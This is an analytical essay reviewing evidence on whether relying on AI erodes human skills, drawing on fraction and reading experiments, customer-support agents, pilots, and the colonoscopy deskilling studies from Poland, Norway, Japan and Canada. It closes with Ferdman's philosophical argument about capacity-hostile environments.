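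AI help can improve learning under other conditions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. People who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. This comparison favors AI more than the one in the Turkish school, where the students without AI had a textbook and their notes. Still, the result is evidence that AI help with a problem doesn't always harm learning.

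### Giving up sooner

People who get quick answers may also become less willing to work through the next problem. Grace Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,222 American adults across three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In the first experiment, people worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant built on GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem's solution, so people could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the last three alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

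| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Test problems solved, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Test problems solved, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Test problems skipped, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Test problems skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated its result. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could pass by copying answers, while people in the control group had to know how to do the problems. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore probably lost many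 of its weakest members before the comparison, while the AI group kept most of its own.

In the second experiment, everyone tried three easy problems without help before the assistant appeared, and the researchers dropped people who got none of them right. This time the exclusions removed about the same share of each group (12% with AI and 13% without). The control group also had a side panel showing worked solutions they had already seen. The panel disappeared before the test, so both groups had something taken off the screen.

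The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, which is small but still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The data are consistent with either a small increase in skipping or none, so this experiment does not establish that AI made people give up more often.

The reading experiment gives stronger evidence on persistence. People read pairs of short texts that took different positions and answered questions about how one author would respond to the other. They did five problems with or without AI, then three without it. The AI group skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The researchers counted an answer in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

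In the fraction experiments, skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skipping accounts for part of the gap in solved problems. Among the problems people tried in the second experiment, the AI group solved roughly 79% and the control group 83%.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After getting answers in seconds, people may come to expect problems to take seconds, so ordinary work feels slow. People who never work through a hard problem may also not find out that they can. The experiments did not test either explanation. The AI users may have had lower solve rates simply because they had less practice than the control group, which had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand.

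The stakes were also very low, since nobody lost money by skipping a fraction problem. That makes skipping a fairly direct sign of unwillingness to try, but an employee with a forecast due on Friday has much more reason to keep going.

#### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. In the final test, those who had mainly got answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's figures.

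The researchers did not assign people to ask for hints or answers, so this result doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. People who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to request answers and to skip problems later. The three groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, which makes a large difference in basic skill less likely, but those problems measure skill only roughly and patience even less precisely.

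People who chose to ignore the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group, although neither group had used AI. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably unusually able or keen. The same kind of difference could explain some or all of the gap between the hint-seekers and the answer-seekers.

#### Brain activity

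*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many in it could not quote from an essay they had just written. These results seem to show a loss of effort, but they don't show that anyone became worse at writing. The ChatGPT group may simply have had less to do, and people may forget sentences they did not write without losing any ability to write. Only 18 people returned for a final session in which the researchers switched who had ChatGPT, too few to settle whether the effects last.

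### What support agents kept

The customer-support study suggests the opposite. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used software outages to see how much of the improvement agents kept when the assistant was unavailable.

During outages, the agents were still more productive than they had been before they had the assistant. New agents would have become faster over those months anyway, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of learning from AI. But the gains were largest among agents who had used the assistant more and followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests that some of the learning came from using it. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, the people who had mainly taken answers did worst. Neither pattern is clearly causal. For example,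 conscientious agents may both follow advice and learn quickly.

One proposed explanation is the quality of the AI's help. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, points out that the support assistant passed on the methods of successful agents, whereas in cases where AI did harm, including the Turkish school, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. But support agents could also edit or ignore the suggestions. And unreliable output can't explain the learning results, because people in the fraction experiments did worse afterwards even though the assistant had the correct solutions.

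A more likely explanation is that agents could reuse the suggestions. An agent who sees a good way to calm an angry customer, or a fix for a common fault, can use it again the following week. A student can't use the answer to one fraction problem to solve the next, and needs the method. In support work, a suggested reply is often the method, or a large part of it, so an agent can learn by copying it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that less-skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, although the assistant wrote some of that text while it was running.

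The agents also did more of the task themselves, since they still had to read the customer's message, decide whether a suggestion suited it and deal with the reply. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that customers' reactions gave agents useful feedback, while students who copied a whole solution skipped the practice. Bjork's work would predict this, but it remains a hypothesis, as Tsipursky acknowledges, because the studies did not vary the feedback. Agents also had many more chances to learn, since they met similar problems over months, while the students had four sessions and the developers less than an hour.

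However, gains at work do not always last. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background who used AI for data science. The consultants' new technical abilities did not persist once they lost access to the AI, so Wiles and colleagues called it an "exoskeleton". A consultant can run an analysis the AI wrote without being able to write any of it, whereas a support agent can usually understand all of a suggested reply.

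The studies also measured different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many issues agents resolved per hour, mostly on the kinds of problems they saw every day. Shen and Tamkin asked developers to explain how code worked and why it failed. An agent can learn which reply works without learning why, and would still resolve more issues per hour during the outages. The lack of understanding would matter when none of the remembered replies could fix a customer's problem.

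## Whether experienced workers lose skills they already have

A doctor who has examined thousands of patients has much more skill to lose than a support agent two months into the job. The doctor already knows how to work without AI, but may lose the regular practice that maintains that skill.

Skills decay at different rates when people stop using them. Research from the 1970s found that pilots who had taken a break from flying mostly kept the hand-eye skills of instrument flight, provided they had learned them well. But after only a few months, they were much worse at carrying out procedures from memory, making calculations and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

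Those pilots had stopped flying, but people who supervise an automated system still go to work every day, so they may not notice that they have stopped practising.

### The operator who has to take over

In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators who monitor automated industrial processes and take control if something goes wrong. They need manual skill to steady the process and thinking skill to find the fault. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched the system for years may have become a beginner again.

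Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable. But as Bainbridge pointed out, people are left with the tasks the designers could not automate. Operators then take control mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill. They may have to step in at short notice without knowing what the system has been doing, according to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020).

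Skill loss is hard to recognise in ordinary work records when AI takes over the easier tasks. Suppose an analyst writes 100 fund reports a year, ten of them on unusual funds. The analyst makes a serious mistake in 5% of the ordinary reports and 30% of the unusual ones, or 7.5% overall. If AI takes over the ordinary reports, the analyst's error rate immediately rises to 30%, even though the analyst has lost no skill. If the rate reaches 40% two years later on equally unusual funds, the extra ten percentage points may be due to skill loss.

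Bainbridge's argument applies to the analyst only if ordinary reports are good practice for unusual ones. They probably are to some extent, since someone who has studied hundreds of normal funds will more easily notice an odd one. But an unusual fund might need a method that the analyst never uses in ordinary reports, and giving up those reports would then take away little useful practice.

Workers need fallback skills when a machine fails or meets a case it cannot handle, but that need can shrink as technology improves. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications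 without opening it. This was never-skilling, because the younger surgeons had never learned the skill, but the need for a skill that experts lose could shrink in the same way. Lacking a fallback skill is most dangerous in the years before the technology can handle its own failures.

### What pilots keep

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of pilots who fly regularly with automation. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary, sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. In one condition the automatic systems flew the aircraft, in another the pilots flew by hand, and in the hardest they flew by hand using only raw instrument readings. The researchers recorded how often a pilot strayed far enough from the correct speed, altitude or course to matter in a real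 flight.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with the thinking parts of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. With everything switched off, pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. "That's flat-out intellectual work," Casner told Inside Science. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), reviewing the evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also list diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next among the skills that suffered.

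Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots became used to automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more informative, because the same pilots had gone without practice in both. This contrast also fits the research from the 1970s.

The researchers thought that whether pilots kept their thinking skills might depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was on. Pilots still practise navigation if they keep predicting the autopilot's next turn, but not if they think about something else. If so, automation need not weaken people's skills as long as they keep doing the thinking. Generative AI makes this harder in one respect, because it can do the thinking for them.

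### Accountants without their software

The accounting case mentioned earlier, published in 2018 by information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, is closer to office work. The accountants had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that when the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

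Pilots watch the instruments while the autopilot flies, but accounting software can do a whole calculation out of sight. Accountants who trust the software can stop following how it reaches its figures. They are then less likely to notice its mistakes, so they have little reason to trust it less. Rinta-Kahila now advises people who use generative AI to be aware of how much they hand over to it and to keep questioning its output.

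The case shows that people can lose a routine professional skill while still working in the profession, even without AI. It provides little evidence of how often or how quickly this happens. It concerns one group of accountants, and some of them may have joined after the system arrived and never learned to do the tasks by hand.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Medicine offers better measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, a type of polyp, or growth, that can turn into cancer. Removing them helps prevent the disease. AI software can analyse the video as the doctor works and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

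The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds one adenoma in a patient and misses three others gets the same credit as a doctor who finds all four. Still, the measure is useful because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

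*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then ran automatically on some days and was off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

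Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.009).

Budzyń and colleagues also report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of patients in whom doctors found one divided by the number in whom they did not. These odds were 226/569, or 0.40, before AI was introduced and 145/503, or 0.29, afterwards. The ratio of the later odds to the earlier odds is about 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss, and differences between doctors, the ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The adjusted odds were therefore 31% lower,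 but the detection rate fell by only about 21% in relative terms, from 28.4% to 22.4% of patients.

Budzyń and Romańczyk said in comments published in The Hospitalist that they had expected at most a small effect, and that the size of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". But other explanations are hard to rule out.

#### Different patients

The trial varied AI use from day to day, but researchers could not randomly assign patients to the months before the software arrived, and the later patients differed in several ways. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. They were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. At those rates, a drop of ten percentage points in the share of older patients would lower overall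 detection by about two percentage points.

The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or older. They were even less able to adjust for the reason for the examination, which they did not know for 37% of patients. That reason can greatly affect how often doctors find polyps. In a later Norwegian study, experienced doctors found larger polyps in about half of the patients returning for surveillance and about a quarter of those with symptoms.

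Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Doctors may also have changed how long they spent looking, but the researchers had no data on that. In a commentary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) calls the missing data an important gap and thinks that some differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. Zhou also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients who were examined without AI.

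The results with AI give some support to these doubts. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI. This was lower than their rate without AI a few months earlier, although the adjusted difference could be due to chance. Skill loss might explain the drop if the software made up for only half of what the doctors had lost. But a change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without AI, even if no doctor had become less skilled.

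#### A few doctors and centres

Detection fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors, and only four doctors improved. The size of the fall varied widely. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, and one of them fell about 12 points from 39.7%.

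A group with an unusually high first result will often score lower the next time, because the first result was partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, called regression to the mean, may explain the large falls at the best centres. They also suggest that doctors who detect more have more to lose. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the fall in the overall rate, because the researchers did not pick the centres for their high scores.

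#### Other measures of detection

Some critics doubt that the doctors lost skill, because other results did not clearly worsen. Margondai and colleagues call this "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The doctors found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and in eight afterwards.

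The first of these figures only weakly supports the critics. The drop from 0.54 to 0.43 is about 20%, nearly the same as the relative drop in the detection rate, and it just misses the usual threshold for significance. The figures for advanced adenomas are more reassuring, but these growths are so rare that the data could not rule out a fall of almost half. If the doctors did miss more adenomas, most of those they missed were probably the less dangerous kind.

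The study also left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can be hard to see and can also lead to cancer. In a reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori agreed that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

#### Less skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments studied how doctors search when they have or expect help, not whether years of help had weakened their skill.

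A doctor who has lost skill needs practice to recover it, while one who looks less carefully because the software will be back tomorrow could improve as soon as the software is gone for good. In either case, patients examined on the days without AI would be worse off.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a third reading. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less at what the tool does well and give more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They do not think this is harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish data contain no sign that the doctors became better at anything else.

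In their reply, printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also cited a 2016 aviation study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation weakens pilots' manual skills. Those skills may therefore hold up less well than Casner's 747 simulator study suggested.

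### Norwegian doctors after AI was gone

Mori also worked on the next major study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

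The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger. They used this measure because it did not require laboratory results. Its weakness is that doctors estimate the size themselves.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

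The rate at which the experienced doctors found polyps fell by 1.1 points between the first and last phases, but this was not a clear change (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six doctors found polyps more often than before and three less often. The odds ratio is adjusted for differences between doctors, but not for changes in their patients. Fewer of the later patients had come for surveillance and more had symptoms, which by itself might lower the rate by about half a point, so the 1.1-point fall may overstate any loss of skill.

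When the researchers compared each of the less experienced doctors with their own earlier results, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), so these doctors had neither clearly learned from the AI nor clearly lost anything. The group's average still kept over half of its earlier gain, mostly because three doctors who had found fewer polyps than average from the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase and so counted for less in the average.

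#### Can both results be right?

The two studies seem to disagree about experienced doctors, but they did not measure the same thing.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| Doctors had to find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI during the later test | Still in use on other days | Withdrawn |
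| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be strongest while people still use the tool and fade after they stop. That would be consistent with the Polish doctors looking less carefully rather than losing skill.

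The result would also fit a real loss followed by recovery. The experienced Norwegian doctors did about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, on average around four months after those they did with AI. If they performed worse in the first 30, they had time to improve, and the average for the whole phase could hide the early drop. The effect is temporary in both explanations, but a hospital whose AI fails would need its doctors to perform well immediately.

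The outcome measured may matter too. A doctor who becomes worse at spotting tiny adenomas would score lower on the Polish measure but the same on the Norwegian one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not find more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked the software or made little use of its advice. If so, they would have relied on it less, and their performance would suffer less when it was removed.

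The results conflict less than they appear to. For doctors who start at 28.3%, the Norwegian interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Polish interval covers falls of roughly two to 11 points. A loss of three or four points would fit both. The Norwegian study makes a loss as large as Poland's six points look unlikely for these doctors, but its researchers planned it to detect a change of five points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

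The studies' results may differ even though their intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between them, so the difference could be real or due to chance. No calculation can determine which, because the studies measured different outcomes in different patients.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. In Norway, each doctor went through the phases in the same order over months or years, during which they might have improved or got worse anyway. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors start with AI, others start without it, and the groups later swap. A change in the patients would then affect both groups at once.

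### Studies from Japan and Canada

If using AI on some days makes doctors do worse on days without it, the same should happen elsewhere. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among patients examined between 2021 and 2023, they compared 2,356 examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The 53 doctors included no novices, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

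Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI kept improving in procedures done without it, while the others showed no clear change. This counts against the Polish result, since these doctors also worked in a centre that regularly used AI. They might still have improved more if the centre had not used AI, because gains from three years of experience can hide a loss of skill.

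*Endoscopy*, the journal that published the study, also ran an editorial called *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. It described the result as reassuring but noted that the study covered one centre and that developers of the AI were on the research team. The editorial also said that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong because all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

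A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. But doctors rarely overlook an invasive cancer, so the pattern may instead mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. Either way, it concerns how well doctors do with the tool, not what they can do without it.

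In a Montreal study, *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) looked at a different skill, judging a polyp's type by eye. They compared doctors' judgements with laboratory results for 2,855 polyps over about four years. The odds of a correct judgement rose by 3.4% a month with AI and by 1.1% a month without it, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

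Despite the paper's title, doctors showed a clear improvement only when they used the tool. There was no sign that their unassisted performance declined, but 12 of the 30 doctors never used the AI. Their results are included in the unassisted average and could hide a decline among the doctors who used it.

### Radiology and other fields

In a 2026 survey of American health workers described by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were concerned about losing skills. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the event that Tanner covered, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Neither the survey responses nor Poon's remark measures whether clinicians' skills have declined.

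Such tests are rare outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence on AI and doctors' diagnoses from four medical databases, searched in July and August 2026. Of its nine main studies, only the Polish one measured what doctors could do unaided after a period of using AI. Sánchez classifies that study's result as a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but cannot establish it. A single reviewer selected the studies by judgement, so the review may have missed some.

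The radiology studies in the review measured how people performed with AI, not whether their own skills declined. In a Swedish screening trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Smaller experiments found that people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. They may have trusted the AI too much at that moment, but this does not show that they had become worse at reading mammograms without it.

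Sánchez's review includes no comparable before-and-after test of pathologists, who examine tissue samples. For software engineers, Margondai and colleagues found only industry data and people's own reports. The trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* also did not test doctors in a later period without AI.

Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues point to two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But those students were still learning mathematics and had teachers who made them practise, unlike an accountant whose software does the same task for ten years. Margondai and colleagues also cite research in which people who relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined more steeply over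 three years. Like the colonoscopy studies, that study followed an ability people already had. But it did not assign anyone to use navigation, so people whose sense of direction was already failing may have used it more.

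## Capacity-hostile environments

Colonoscopy studies can show whether doctors have become worse at finding polyps, but not whether people who rely on AI also become worse at thinking or dealing with one another. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, argues that this broader loss depends largely on people's surroundings. She calls the harmful ones capacity-hostile environments.

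Her argument has five steps:

1. Using certain human capacities well is part of a flourishing life.
2. People build these capacities through long practice, in which they gain control over their own actions and learn from others who value the capacity.
3. People's surroundings strongly affect whether they get this practice.
4. AI can narrow those surroundings by taking over the activities in which people would have practised.
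5. Willpower alone is therefore an inadequate remedy, and people owe it to each other to provide surroundings that encourage practice.

Ferdman defines a human capacity as a basic power that people use in many activities. She lists thinking and practical judgement, moral and social abilities such as caring for others, creativity, and the will to keep going when something is hard. Physical capacities also count, but she leaves them aside. Her view is a form of perfectionism, which holds that using these capacities well is itself part of a good life. For example, someone who climbs Everest achieves something that a passenger who reaches the summit by helicopter does not.

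Ferdman compares building a capacity to learning a skill. Skilled people decide when to begin and adjust what they do as they go, whereas something triggers a habit. They gain this control slowly, partly by failing and trying again. They usually also need a mentor to teach them how to do the work and why it is worth doing well. A junior analyst who watches a senior colleague spend half an hour on one doubtful figure learns how much accuracy matters.

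She explains the role of surroundings with the idea of an affordance, an action that an environment makes possible or encourages. A library, for example, gives people the chance to read. That chance may not be enough, because people tend to do what their surroundings encourage. Tollon (2024) likewise argues in *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics* that any theory of living well must account for context.

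A capacity-hostile environment offers too few chances to develop and use capacities. The harm is greatest when this shortage lasts and discourages people from looking for practice elsewhere. Automation can create such an environment by taking away routine work, as Bainbridge warned.

Ferdman thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" who resist every easy option. Willpower is also one of the capacities at risk, so a remedy that depends on it may not work for the people who most need help.

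Researchers could test her claims about practice and surroundings, but no experiment could settle whether using one's capacities is part of a good life or whether people owe each other the conditions for it.

### Why losing a skill may be harmless

Ferdman distinguishes capacities from skills in particular activities, such as basket-weaving, navigation or coding. People have always lost such skills as technology changed, and the loss may do no harm if they use the time saved to learn others. She argues that losing a capacity should always worry us, because it makes a person's whole life worse.

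By this distinction, a doctor who finds fewer adenomas has lost a skill. That loss matters to patients, but the doctor may still reason as well as ever about everything else. Most of the experiments on AI and learning also measured particular skills, such as solving fraction problems or using a programming library. The reading experiment came closest to testing a capacity. People skipped more problems after losing their AI help, which may reflect a weaker will to persist, at least for a few minutes.

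Ferdman is less careful with the evidence than with the concepts. She cites the survey by Lee and colleagues as evidence that critical thinking is eroding, although the survey didn't test anyone's thinking. She also cites the Polish colonoscopy study among the findings that AI weakens doctors' reasoning, although the study only counted adenomas.

Skills and capacities are also hard to separate in practice, because people practise thinking only through particular activities, such as writing programs or making forecasts. Losing one such activity may be harmless, but a person who loses most of them may have no way left to practise thinking. Ferdman makes a similar point about automation. A washing machine spares people drudgery, but she worries about the combined effect of tools that write, search, plan, navigate and make decisions.

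Ferdman also uses this combined effect to answer a critic. In *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function*, Wittingslow (2024) liked her earlier work on technology and flourishing but saw no good reason to limit it to digital tools, since other tools also shape what people can do. In *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, Ferdman (2024) largely accepted that digital tools do not differ in kind from other tools, but replied that they still deserve special attention because they spread so quickly and can replace so much human activity. For example, a navigation app tells people where to turn, so they no longer have to build a mental picture of the area. She added that if enough people stop using an ability, society may stop valuing it, and then even fewer people will try to develop it.

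### Three axes

Ferdman proposes judging an AI system, as part of its surroundings, along three axes:

- **Range of affordances:** how many activities that use human capacities the environment offers and encourages.
- **Bodily involvement:** how far people act and meet in person instead of only through a screen.
- **Interaction with other people:** how far people develop their capacities alongside others who value them, instead of dealing mainly with a machine.

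Ferdman applies them to AI personal assistants, which people use to organise their days and even to find a purpose in life. She draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that plans settle a choice, so that a person can stop deliberating, and coordinate that person's actions over time and with other people. For example, someone who decides to become a nurse has settled on a career and must then fit the training around a job and a family.

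Now suppose this person asks an assistant for a career plan, adjusts the plan and follows it. In Ferdman's view, the person has gone from making plans to following them. The person responds to suggestions instead of starting the planning, which makes the activity more like a habit than a skill. If the plan fails, the person can blame the assistant and may learn less from the failure. Someone who would once have asked a friend for advice also loses a chance to deepen the friendship. On the three axes, the assistant leaves the person with fewer decisions to practise on, less in-person contact and less involvement with people who care how things turn out.

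One of her examples, the scheduling app Sunsama, fits this account only partly. It puts tasks into free slots and reminds users to take breaks, but it also prompts them to set priorities and link each task to a larger goal, so users who take those prompts seriously are still making plans.

Ferdman accepts that using an assistant to plan a daily schedule or talk through one's goals does not in itself create a hostile environment. She worries about people who hand over most of their planning. Her article is a work of philosophy and presents no new data, so it can explain how a loss of capacity might happen but cannot establish that one has.

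### Two offices with the same tool

To apply the three axes to office work, suppose the investment firm gives the same AI tool to its offices in Bristol and Leeds.

In Bristol, a junior analyst starts each report by writing half a page on what the client has to decide and which comparison would help. The tool then writes a draft. Every Tuesday the juniors defend their drafts to a senior analyst, and sometimes they throw one out.

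In Leeds, the tool turns clients' requests directly into finished reports. The juniors work alone at home and have to approve 40 reports a day. Reports they reject don't count towards the 40.

| Axis | Bristol | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Range of affordances | Juniors frame problems, choose comparisons and revise drafts | Juniors approve or reject reports |
| Bodily involvement | A weekly meeting around a table | Screen only |
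| Interaction with other people | Colleagues question each draft and explain what would improve it | Almost none |

By these criteria, Leeds is capacity-hostile and Bristol is not. Both use the same software, so the firm could not have discovered this difference by examining the software alone.

A workplace can permit an activity without encouraging it. A junior in Leeds is allowed to think hard about a report, but has about 11 minutes for each if there are 40 to finish in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Spending an hour on each of five reports would leave about four minutes for each of the other 35.

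The Bristol juniors no longer build forecasts by hand, so they may miss out on something too. On Ferdman's account, this gap in skill could be harmless if they still exercise their judgement. It would be more harmful if people need to use a forecasting method themselves before they can judge it well.

Some freelancers may already work in conditions like those in Leeds. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that generative AI is deskilling them by changing the kind of work clients offer. Many freelancers lack the mentors and support in using AI that employees may have, and they build their skills mainly through paid work for clients. If that work becomes checking AI output, they lose their main source of practice. The argument is plausible, but only tests of unassisted performance could show that freelancers have lost skill.

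### Other views of a good life

Someone who thinks a good life is simply a happy one can reject Ferdman's argument at its first step. They would see no loss in a person contentedly following an assistant's plans for 40 years. In the talk abstract *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, Ferdman proposes a political morality that "regulates against" capacity-hostile AI environments. Government involvement makes the disagreement more serious, because such rules would also bind people who do not share her idea of a good life.

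One reply is that her view has wide support. University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) points out that Aristotle, Kant, John Stuart Mill and Motsamai Molefe all thought people had a duty to develop their faculties, with help from the community and the state. But people can accept this duty and still oppose enforcing it. Mill argued against coercing adults for their own good.

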